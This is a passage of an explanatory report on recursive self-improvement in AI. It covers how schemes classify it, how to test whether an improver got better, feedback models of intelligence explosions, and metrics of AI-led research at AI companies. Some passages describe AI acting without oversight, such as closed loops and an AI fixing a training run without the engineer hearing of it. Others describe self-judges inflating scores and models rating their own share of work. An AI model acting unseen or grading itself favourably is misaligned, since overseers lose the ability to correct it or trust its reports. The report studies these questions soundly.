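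3. **Recursive improvement**, or strong self-improvement, also makes the software better at improving its successors. In a longer version of the paper, Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, described this as getting "better at getting better".

The bottom level stops people from mistaking rewriting for progress. A new disguise helps the virus, but only by restoring the advantage it lost when antivirus companies learned to recognise the old one.

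Yampolskiy also ruled out two things that look recursive. One is running a compiler, a program that turns source code into fast machine instructions, on its own source code. He suggested that the compiler might gain 20% in speed the first time, 3% the second, and soon nothing. Each pass can make the compiler faster, but it doesn't add any new optimizations.

A system that buys more memory will perform better but won't be better at improving itself, whereas one that designs a faster kind of memory might be. This distinction is less clear for today's agents, since an agent with twice as many computers can test twice as many changes to itself and so improve faster without a better method. To tell a better method from extra hardware, an experimenter has to give the original and modified versions of the agent the same computing budget.

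Yampolskiy called improvement direct if the system makes all the changes itself and indirect if it works with people or other systems. One example of indirect improvement is computer scientists using better software to build better AI. Yampolskiy doubted that this was self-improvement, because the scientists themselves stay the same.

### Levels at which a system can change

Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks, asked where in a system the change happens. He listed six levels:

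- **Hardware:** faster computers, or more of them.
- **Learning:** new data, knowledge or training.
- **Code:** anything from fixing a bug to replacing the central algorithm.
- **Goals:** what the system aims at, or how it interprets its aims.
- **Outside resources:** money, energy, allies and so on.
- **Number of AIs:** copies of the system, or new agents that work with it.

A list like this helps anyone who monitors a system, because a check at one level can miss changes at another. If an agent made a hundred copies of itself and borrowed money to run them, comparing its code with last month's would show no difference. The levels also overlap, because learning changes a neural network's weights, which determine much of its behavior, as code does in a conventional program.

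Changes to goals fit the definition of self-improvement less well than the other kinds do. Turchin defines self-improvement as an agent changing itself to reach its goal better, so if the goal changes too, there is no fixed standard for judging improvement. A chess program that switched its goal from winning to drawing might succeed far more often without playing any better.

Turchin's definition of recursive self-improvement is also broader than Yampolskiy's. It covers any series of self-improvements in which later ones use the results of earlier ones. An agent could qualify by earning money, buying computers with it, and using them to earn more. Turchin treats getting better at self-improvement as a special case, which he calls meta-improvement. Whether the money-making agent is improving recursively therefore depends on which definition is used.

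### What is improved, and who validates it

The first dimension of the grid by Chen and colleagues is what the system improves. Most of their papers, which date from 2024 to 2026, fall into four categories:

| What improves | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in use | Revising an answer, rewriting a harness | 393 |
| Weights, through training | STaR | 340 |
| The evaluator | Training a better judge of answers | 318 |
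| The research process | Running AI experiments | 139 |

The other 60 papers are about theory, limits and safety. The second dimension of the grid is the degree of human validation:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person reviews each change, as when a programmer approves code that an AI wrote.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** an automatic signal, such as a test result, guides the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy.
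- **Closed loop:** the system proposes, validates and applies its changes without human review.

Nearly all the work is human-on-the-loop, and closed loops are rare in every category. Of the combinations with almost no work, Chen and colleagues consider the closed loop that improves its own evaluator the most important.

The paper counts are a rough guide at best. Chen and colleagues found 871 papers in a general search, then added 379 from areas it had covered poorly, including evaluators, so the 318 papers on evaluators don't show that evaluators get almost as much attention as training. The survey also sorted papers mainly by keywords in their titles and abstracts, gives no count for each cell of the grid, and can't include what AI companies keep private.

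The definition of "human-on-the-loop" may also partly explain why so many systems fall into that category. Researchers normally look at their results before publishing an experiment, so almost any published system has had some kind of human audit, even if it ran without human involvement.

A-Evolve-Training, for example, improved a model with 30 billion weights over several weeks and four rounds, with no person involved. It chose changes to the data and training recipe, launched the training runs and decided what to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry had 0.87, and came eighth out of about 4,000. Partway through, the system's internal score was reaching record highs while its external score wasn't improving, so it began treating a high internal score as a reason to reject a change. It doesn't fill the empty cell, because people had set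 the objective and an external score was still available to correct the internal one.

A closed loop isn't necessarily advanced, either. Self-Refine, one of the simplest methods in the survey, is closed when the model is the only critic of its own work. In an experiment called Mirror Loop, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they already had. A single outside check in round three made their revisions more substantive again. According to Chen and colleagues, developers of such methods have largely gone back to outside checks, giving up some autonomy for more reliable results.

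### What improves, and what drives it

Liu and colleagues also begin with what improves, but divide it into the output, model, harness, environment and improver. Their other dimension is the feedback that guides the changes. It can come from people, the environment (a failed test, for example) or an AI judge. In the fourth kind, "evolving feedback", the method of judging also changes as the system gains experience.

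Where the feedback comes from is separate from who approves the result. An agent might get all its feedback from automatic tests while a person still approves every change. Chen and colleagues would call this human-in-the-loop, and Liu and colleagues would call the feedback environment-grounded.

Liu and colleagues arrange the research into seven milestones:

1. Refining output
2. Training the model
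3. Evolving the harness
4. Building environments to learn in
5. Automating feedback
6. Evolving the agent and its environment together
7. Approaching recursive self-improvement

Self-Refine belongs to the first milestone, STaR to the second and STOP to the seventh. A system doesn't have to reach them in order. For instance, STOP reaches the seventh without the second because it never trains its model.

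Their list of 51 representative benchmarks and test procedures shows roughly where the work is concentrated: 29 concern the harness, nine the model, eight the improver and five the environment. At least 40 rely partly or wholly on feedback from the environment. Only three involve evolving feedback, and two of those also concern the improver. None combines evolving feedback with changes to a harness or an environment. The list is only a selection, but it is consistent with Chen and colleagues' claim that systems rarely change their own standards.

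Cost may be one reason there are so many harness studies. Chen and colleagues point out that studying a model in use requires only paid access to it, while studying training requires expensive processors. If cost is a reason, the crowded cells show what is cheap to study and easy to check, which may not be where the largest improvements are.

### Genetic, memetic and cooperative improvement

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues name three kinds of recursive self-improvement by analogy with how people became more capable:

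- **Genetic:** AI improves the code, designs or hardware of its successors.
- **Memetic:** AI produces something that saves effort later, such as a proof, a tool, a set of notes or training data. The game-playing program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by learning from its own games, while its design stayed fixed.
- **Cooperative:** a group of AIs divides up its work, and uses the resources this saves to grow or specialise further. The human example is Einstein, who couldn't have worked out general relativity if he'd had to farm or hunt for his food.

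Memetic improvement resembles the cultural growth that Yudkowsky called weak. Genewein and colleagues think culture has done much more than genes to make people capable in our recent past. Self-improvement weak in Yudkowsky's sense can therefore still have enormous effects. They add that genetic improvement might matter more for AI than it did for people, since an AI can change its code quickly.

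There is less evidence for cooperative self-improvement. Today's groups of agents are often copies of one general model with different instructions, and they gain mostly by working in parallel, not by specialising. Adding copies, one of Turchin's levels, wouldn't count as cooperative improvement unless the group reinvested what it saved.

Genewein and colleagues say that weak, non-autonomous loops of recursive improvement are arguably already operating, such as AI-assisted chip design and automatic tuning of training settings. "Weak" here seems to mean that people still do part of the work. In Yampolskiy's terms, such loops are indirect. They could be weak in this sense even if the improver were getting much better.

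### Four examples in six schemes

The placements below apply each scheme's definitions to the four examples. "Outside" means that the scheme doesn't cover the example.

| Scheme | Virus | Revised answer (Self-Refine) | Training on filtered output (STaR) | Edited improver (STOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Outside | Weak at most | Weak | Strong, or weak if the fixed model is the improver |
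| Yampolskiy | Modification | Outside: the software stays the same | Improvement | Recursive, if the new improver is better |
| Turchin | Code | Outside: the agent stays the same | Learning | Code |
| Chen and colleagues | Outside | Behaviour in use, closed loop | Weights, human-on-the-loop | Behaviour in use, human-on-the-loop |
| Liu and colleagues | Outside | Output, AI feedback | Model, environment feedback | Improver, environment feedback |
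| Genewein and colleagues | Outside | Memetic, if something reuses the answer | Memetic | Genetic |

The schemes differ most over STOP. Chen and colleagues have no separate category for the improver, so they put an agent that rewrites its own method of improvement, as STOP does, in the same column as a model that fixes a typo. Liu and colleagues put the two at opposite ends of their roadmap. Their scheme is therefore more useful to someone worried about recursive self-improvement, though it doesn't record whether anyone reviews the changes.

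Revising an answer is hard to classify as self-improvement because nothing lasting changes. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) solves this by giving adaptation within a single task its own level, L1. At L2, a fixed updater changes the model or harness, and at L3 the updater itself changes.

### Has any system reached the strong level?

In July 2026, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang wrote in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no deployed system had convincingly reached Yampolskiy's top level. They put nearly all current language models and agents, including Self-Refine, STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine, at the middle level. They call that level "Weak RSI" (recursive self-improvement), although Yampolskiy didn't consider it recursive.

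Yampolskiy made a stronger claim in a 2015 paper, where he called recursive self-improvement purely theoretical and said that no working software was known to do it. Yet in the same paper he credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with concrete algorithms for it, starting with a 1987 system that evolved better ways of evolving programs. He also mentions a 2001 neural network that learned an excellent learning algorithm for one simple class of mathematical functions. These statements are hard to reconcile unless recursive self-improvement requires more than an improver that gets better in some small domain.

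Yampolskiy thought that a truly recursive system would escape diminishing returns and that its improvements would become larger over time. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang require only that the improvement mechanism has itself improved, which is much easier to satisfy. A system that made its improver twice as good and then got stuck would meet their condition but not Yampolskiy's.

There is good evidence that some research systems meet that easier standard. On an unfamiliar task, experienced hyperagents produced much better successors than a new one did, and MetaRSI-v1 gained more with its revised improver than without it. Both results come from experiments, not deployed products. The claim about deployed systems may well have been right, but it does not mean that nobody had built an improver that improved itself.

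#### What people mean by "recursive"

Whether a paper calls its system recursively self-improving is poor evidence of whether the system is. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) read 114 studies of self-improving systems for *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. Researchers described their systems as recursively self-improving in 90 of the studies, but claimed in only 26 that the improver itself had become better.

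Many researchers use the term more loosely. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any system that modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the revised version both for later tasks and for further changes. The survey includes A-MEM, which organises an agent's notes and revises the links between them, but could do this without getting better at taking notes.

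#### The swap test

Chen, Zhu and Zheng say that showing one improver is better than another requires a swap test, which compares an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point. Suppose an agent passes 40% of its tasks. The old and new improvers each get a copy of that agent, 20 attempts to improve it and the same amount of computing. The experimenter then tests each improver's best successor on tasks that were not used to select it. If the old improver's successor passes 46% and the new one's passes 55%, and the gap persists when the experimenter repeats the whole procedure, the new improver is better, at least on tasks of that kind.

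A better final agent doesn't show that the improver got better, because a fixed improver could have produced it. Nor does an agent's ability to edit its improver, because the edits may be useless. Zhang and colleagues compared a full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the improver changes with one in which it stays frozen, but this isn't enough either. After a few rounds the two improvers are working on different agents, and one may do better only because it has a better agent to work on.

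Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some relevant comparison, but only four compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with matched budgets. Only 22% of the 90 studies tested the results of two or more complete reruns, so many of the reported gains could be partly due to luck.

The scores can also be wrong. In one study that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's answers, but accuracy on a hidden test did not improve. In another, a robot's new skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task they were meant for.

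#### Separating change from proven gain

Some recent scales use separate levels for changing the improvement process and for showing that the change helped. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) rates a system L2 if it revises part of its improvement process and later updates use the revision. It rates the system L3 only if a controlled comparison shows that the revised improver does better. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes a similar distinction by Duan and colleagues, between "structural" and "effective" versions of their top level. A system with a revised but untested improver would thus be L3 in *Vision in the Era of Agents* but L2 on the physical AI scale. This split is clearly better than a single "strong" level, because people can agree that a system has changed its improver while disagreeing about whether the change helped.

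*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) applies a six-level scale, from L0 to L5, to a simulated robot whose harness could change. The researchers set the criteria for the upper levels in advance. The robot reached L3 by making improvements that carried over between tasks. It also adopted one change to its own method of improvement, which would qualify as L4, but repeated runs didn't show a clear advantage. L5 requires a verified and safe recursive gain. The robot failed the safety criterion because it touched the table in two test episodes when using harnesses from the revised method, and never did so with harnesses from the original method.

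A company could fairly easily run a swap test on a deployed agent that changes only its harness. It would need to keep an old copy of the improver, give the old and new versions the same agent and budget, and have someone independent grade the results. The test would cost far more for a system that trains its own successor, because each improver would need at least one full training run, and several to rule out luck.

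## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

A swap test can show that a new improver is better than the old one, but not how long the improvements will continue. One proposal is therefore to classify a self-improving process by the strength of its feedback, meaning how much further improvement each improvement leads to, regardless of what the system can do now. Economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham take this approach in a 2026 METR note, written while both were at METR. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people define it so differently. Some apply it to any feedback, while others require faster-than-exponential growth or a system that needs no human help.

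### From Good's argument to Hall's threshold

The idea of runaway feedback is usually traced to the British mathematician I. J. Good. The philosopher Toby Ord quotes Good's 1965 argument in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

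Even if every machine designs a better machine, as Good said it would, the total gain can be limited. Suppose the first successor is better by 10 points on some scale, the next by 5, the one after that by 2.5, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. The total gain never exceeds 20 points.

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a premise that would fill this gap. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes it as the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer is also 10% better at designing such systems, so the gains need not shrink.

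This premise has two problems. A designer might be 10% better and still make less progress, because the remaining improvements are 20% harder to find. It is also unclear what "10% more intelligent" means. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points. Elo is the logarithm of a player's strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether a gain is "proportionate" depends on which measure we use.

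Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asked whether there is a level of ability above which a program can improve itself without limit. Hall compared this possible threshold for minds to universality in computing, where a machine with a few basic operations can compute anything that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.

Hall's evidence against a threshold was that every known learner seems to get stuck. Chimpanzees learn a good deal but will never build even a chimp-level AI. People learn quickly as children and then slow down, without any runaway growth in intelligence. AI programs such as Eurisko stopped making progress. As evidence for a threshold, Hall noted that evolution did not stop at single-celled life, and that science as a whole has no obvious limit, even though each scientist has one. Hall found the argument from science the most convincing, because anyone who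 could build a machine with human-level intelligence could build a community of such machines.

Hall also guessed that the average person falls just below the threshold. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might then get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 might take off. The figure of 140 is little more than a guess based on how intelligent research scientists tend to be. The argument from science is better, but it shows at most that improvement can continue, not that it gets easier. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up without limit, yet each is smaller than the last. A program above Hall's threshold could therefore still improve more slowly every year.

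### Feedback of 0.8 and 1.1

Suppose the first improvement raises a system's capability by one unit, and each improvement leads to another that is 0.8 times as large. The total gain, 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ..., approaches 1 / (1 − 0.8), or five units. If each improvement is instead 1.1 times as large as the one before, the total grows without limit.

| Improvements so far | Total at 0.8 | Total at 1.0 | Total at 1.1 |
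|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 20 | 57.3 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 50 | 1,164 |

The same arithmetic applies to epidemics, which die out if each patient infects 0.8 others on average and spread if each infects 1.1. The two epidemics look similar at first, as the steady and accelerating agents did. Feedback below one can still matter a great deal, since at 0.8 the total improvement is five times the original.

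### Burtsev's ratio

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a similar number for the whole system that produces AI, including its human researchers and its computers:

R = χa / σ

- **a** is the recursive gain, or how much an improvement in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
- **χ** is the operational closure, the fraction of that gain that survives review, testing and training and reaches a successor.
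- **σ** is the hardening of the frontier, or how much less productive research becomes as the easier improvements run out.

For example, suppose a better model could make later research 3% more productive, but half of this gain is lost because the company can't test the model's ideas fast enough. Finding the improvement has also used up some of the easy ideas, which makes further research 2% less productive. R is then 0.5 × 3 / 2, or 0.75, and the effect of the improvement fades over successive rounds. If the company tested ideas more efficiently and kept 80% of the gain, R would be 1.2 and the effect would grow, even though the model would be no more capable.

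Operational closure (χ) is different from autonomy. A company whose staff review the AI's work quickly and well can have a high χ, while an agent that runs unattended has a low χ if most of its work fails evaluation.

R also doesn't measure speed. In Burtsev's simplest model, hiring more people or buying more computers makes progress faster without changing R. A rich company could therefore improve its models very quickly with R below one, while a poorer company with R above one improved its models more slowly. A rapidly rising benchmark score, or a time horizon that doubles every few months, doesn't show whether R is above or below one.

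#### The role of delay

An improvement helps later research only after the company has built it into a working successor. Burtsev calls the time this takes τ. This delay limits how quickly improvements can build on each other, but it doesn't affect whether R exceeds one. With an R of 1.2 and a six-month delay, the effect of an extra improvement can grow by at most 44% a year (1.2 × 1.2), however many computers the company has. With a three-month delay, it could roughly double each year.

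Some models of self-improvement have a singularity, a date by which ability becomes infinite. Ord shows that this can't happen if each round takes some minimum time, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. A 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff has no such minimum. In it, AI researchers double the speed of computers and therefore work twice as fast themselves. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Nobody expects a development cycle to shrink to nothing, though, so a singularity is probably an artefact of the mathematics. Growth could still be faster than exponential.

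#### Below one and briefly above it

Burtsev ran the model with several strengths of feedback. Every run had a half-year delay and a fixed limit on ability, with AGI set halfway to the limit and ASI four fifths of the way.

| Recursive gain (a) | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 (R always below one) | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 (R briefly a little above one) | 12.9 | 11.8 |
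| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev took the 24 years from expert surveys that put human-level AI around 2050 and chose most of the other values to illustrate different patterns, so these results are not forecasts. The second row still shows that feedback can bring ASI forward by about 22 years without ever reaching the threshold.

In every run, R eventually falls towards zero as research approaches the limit and σ rises. A new approach to AI could move the limit and start another period of rapid growth, so R for the same research programme might rise above one and fall below it several times. A label based on R would therefore need a date, just as a performance score does.

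R also depends on what we count as the system. Suppose two companies each have an internal R of 0.7, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published work and shared tools. Together their R is 1.1, which is above one, but a regulator who checked each company separately would find only 0.7.

#### What someone would have to measure

Estimating R requires knowing how much a more capable model speeds up later research (a), what fraction of the possible gain reaches the next model (χ), and how fast progress is getting harder (σ). The length of the development cycle and the flow of improvements between companies also matter. Burtsev has no direct estimates of a, χ or σ. σ is especially hard to measure because the speed of progress reflects both improvements in AI and the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems.

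Even a good estimate wouldn't replace a rating of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) distinguishes narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Feedback could make the narrow abilities improve at an accelerating rate while the broad ones hardly benefit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) gives a reason to expect some of this. An agent can quickly test a change to AI software, whereas advances in biology may depend on slow and expensive experiments.

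### The economists' condition

Economists have a similar threshold, which they derive from a standard model of research:

growth of A per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, or the amount of AI work it can do per unit of computing power, and *L* is the amount of research labour. The two exponents represent two kinds of diminishing returns, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls by their usual nicknames. λ is below one if researchers "step on each other's toes", so that doubling their number less than doubles their output. β is above zero if research "fishes out" the easy ideas.

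If the number of human researchers is fixed, the percentage growth rate of *A* falls as *A* rises, because ideas get harder to find. But once AI does all the research, *L* is the available computing power multiplied by *A*, so better software also adds AI researchers. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than one.

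This is a simple case of Burtsev's ratio. λ replaces χa, because it determines how much an improvement adds to later research, and β replaces σ. The economists' version does not include delay.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the condition to many fields of research and to the whole economy. Better software might help engineers design better chips, and higher output can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if all these loops together overcome diminishing returns. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they say more simply that every dollar the economy spends on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. So software feedback that is too weak by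 itself could still produce explosive growth when combined with feedback from the rest of the economy, though loops that involve building factories would be slower.

Ord points out that this kind of model describes an explosion of efficiency, not intelligence, because it increases the number of AI researchers without making any of them cleverer. Hall had similarly warned that greater speed doesn't by itself give a mind new abilities. But if Hall was right about the scientific community, a large enough number of human-level researchers might suffice.

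### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

The most common objection is that research gets harder. Chan and colleagues note that in fields such as computer hardware, farming and drug development, sustaining the same rate of progress has taken far more research labour over time. This shows that β is above zero, but an explosion is still possible if λ is larger than β.

Researchers usually test this by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the research effort behind them has grown. According to Epoch AI, if algorithms have improved faster, the returns to research (r) are high enough for full automation to lead to an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that software progress probably has outpaced research effort. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior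 staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times faster about a year and a half after full automation.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the feedback at the current level of automation. They multiplied three numbers, and the feedback sustains an acceleration by itself if the product is above one:

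1. **The return to research effort.** This is r again. They put it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
2. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They put this at 6.5, meaning that a 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.
3. **The effect of capability on research effort.** They had almost no direct evidence for this, so they calculated how large it would have to be. The answer was about 15% more research effort per point.

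One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. A rough comparison comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so the product is about 0.6.

The real figure for that period was probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineering doesn't speed up the rest of research by the same amount. But 9% is an average over a period when the benefit was rising, so the latest models may add more per point. The result is also very sensitive to r. If r were 1.5, in the middle of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, the requirement would fall from 15% to about 10%. The requirement could be higher if research effort has recently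 grown faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The feedback was therefore probably still too weak by mid-2026 for a self-sustaining acceleration, but the margin isn't reliable. Chan and colleagues also think that AI hasn't yet reached the threshold and that newer systems are getting closer to it.

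### Limits on experiments and automation

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, so if a company had a million AI researchers but no additional computers, most of them might spend their time waiting. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

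Whether each improvement makes the next one easier depends heavily on how large the experiments have to be. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do this. However, some algorithms show their full benefit only at large scale, so a small test could lead a company to reject a good idea.

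Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could learn more with little effort by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would barely help, computing power is probably the bottleneck.

Tasks that only people can do might also hold research back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which the feedback depends on the slower of two processes: how fast the amount of available AI work grows, and how fast the share of tasks that still need people shrinks. Adding AI researchers doesn't help if that share shrinks too slowly. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. That is true in their model, but nobody has good data on which tasks will remain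 hard to automate.

A bottleneck can also cut an acceleration short. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training about 1.8 times as efficient overall. Even if that process used no computing power at all, training would only be twice as efficient.

### Can the growth last?

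The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned the assumption that explosive growth would continue. Citing Thorstad, Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, is a strong assumption. They add that growth in finite natural systems usually slows long before it reaches a singularity, producing an S-shaped curve.

This objection would apply even if somebody proved that the feedback is above one today. Suppose the second improvement is 1.1 times as large as the first, but the multiplier then falls by 0.05 each round as ideas run out. The improvements grow for a while and then shrink, and their total is a little over nine times the first, which is less than twice what a constant multiplier of 0.8 would produce.

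Ord agrees that growth would eventually stop and doubts that anyone working on these models expects an infinite result. The models only need to be right for a while. If ability levelled off at a million times its present level, that limit would do little to reassure people living through the steep part of the S-shaped curve. Burtsev's fastest run also has a fixed limit, and it still goes from AGI to ASI in less than six months.

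Thorstad's objection therefore works well against Hall's improvement "without limit", and against any argument that treats one measurement above 1 as proof of an explosion. It is much weaker against the possibility of a short burst of very rapid progress. Predicting such a burst would require an estimate of how long the feedback could stay above 1, but the estimates of r rely on historical growth rates from a period when people still did most of the research.

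## Scales for how much AI research is done by AI

How far those historical rates still apply depends on how much AI research AI now does. Forecasters have mostly judged this from proxies that are easier to measure, such as computing power and time horizons. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues that these proxies leave out much of the job. An agent that can fine-tune a small model may still be unable to run five projects at once in a million-line codebase without a clear criterion for success.

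One proposal is to list the tasks that make up AI research and development (R&D) and rate how far AI has automated each one. Economists already use a database called O*NET to track automation across about 1,000 American jobs, but its task descriptions are too broad for AI research. For the job closest to AI research, the first task listed is analysing problems to develop solutions that involve computer hardware and software, which covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

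### Epoch AI's six levels

Epoch AI's own list has over sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the research cycle. The "Run" category, for instance, covers watching training runs for trouble, keeping large computer clusters working, and keeping the service reliable for users. Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5, also written as AL0 to AL5.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
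| AL0: Not used | Adds nothing | Everything |
| AL1: Marginal | Is occasionally convenient for lookups, brainstorming or polishing write-ups | Work much as before |
| AL2: Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive, and review everything |
| AL3: Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and stitch the pieces together |
| AL4: Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
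| AL5: Autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

Suppose a training run starts to go wrong. At AL1, an engineer might ask a chatbot what usually causes such a fault, then investigate alone. At AL2, the AI writes a script that plots the relevant measurements. At AL3, it tests several causes that the engineer suspects. At AL4, the engineer asks it to find and fix the fault, and approves the repair. At AL5, the AI notices the fault, repairs it and continues the run, possibly without the engineer ever hearing about it.

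These levels resemble the general scales of autonomy, but they apply to individual tasks within a company's research rather than to an agent. The same model could be at AL4 for repairing training runs and AL1 for deciding which runs are worth starting.

Epoch AI's first ratings were its researchers' own judgements, and they call the method quite subjective. They hope a better version could produce a trend for forecasters to extend, such as the fraction of tasks that AI has automated. That fraction would depend heavily on how the tasks are divided. If AI has automated four tasks out of ten, the fraction is 40%, but splitting one of those four into three smaller tasks makes it six out of twelve, or 50%. Weighting each task by the hours people spend on it doesn't help much, because those hours fall as AI takes over, and a fully automated task would have zero weight.

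A list based on how people work could mislead in other ways. Human researchers write memos to share what they have learned, but AI systems might communicate differently, in which case a low rating for memo-writing wouldn't mean slower research. Epoch AI also concedes in a footnote that AI might make progress by a route that doesn't resemble human research. The list would not capture that progress.

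### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to coordinate a slowdown. The company also released figures on how well people can oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power.

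"Leads" is also Epoch AI's name for AL4, the level at which a person still supervises and approves the work, so the 26% is not work that Claude does by itself. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic worries AI will make more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take, as it moves from collaborating to leading.

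The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may or may not reflect an enormous change in what Claude can do, because the share of tasks above a cut-off can jump when the underlying change is modest. Suppose Claude did 70% of the work on a large group of tasks in February and 80% in August, and a rater counts 75% or more as "leading". Claude would lead none of those tasks in February and all of them in August. A large change can also leave the share the same. A company whose tasks all moved from AL1 to AL3 would still report that AI led none of them. The shares at all six levels are therefore much more informative than the share at one.

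The more serious weakness is that Anthropic's own models did much of the rating. A model might overestimate AI's share of the work, perhaps because it can read everything the AI wrote but not the spoken conversations in which researchers decided what to ask for. If the rater overestimated equally in both months, Claude's share must still have grown a lot, but the true share in August could be well below 26%. If a newer model rated the later work, even the comparison between months would be doubtful. For this reason, Iacob and colleagues discarded all their old scores whenever their evaluator changed.

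A fairly easy remedy is for people to rate a random sample of the same work without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor these metrics, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators would be well placed to rate the sample.

Computing power is easier to check than how much of the research AI does. Wheatley quotes Anthropic's view that computing power is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research, so an agreement to slow down might measure that instead. But a record of how a company used its computers doesn't show whether a person or an AI decided what to run on them.

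Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the index, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The mid-2027 prediction is a natural reading of the trend, but the year-end one requires tasks to move from AL4 to AL5. The share of tasks at AL4 doesn't measure that move, and the remaining tasks are likely to be the hardest for AI.

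### Carrying out experiments and choosing them

It also matters which part of the work AI leads. The best published evidence on this is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026 by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They divide the company's history into stages:

1. **2021–2023:** people wrote the code and documents themselves.
2. **2023–2025:** they copied short pieces of code from chatbots.
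3. **2025–2026:** coding agents wrote and edited whole files.
4. **Mid-2026:** agents ran code and delegated hours of work to other agents.
5. **"20XX?":** agents build and train new models themselves.

The stages describe tools, so they are looser than Epoch AI's levels. A company in the fourth stage might have some tasks at AL4 and others at AL1. Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic hadn't reached the last stage and that recursive self-improvement isn't inevitable.

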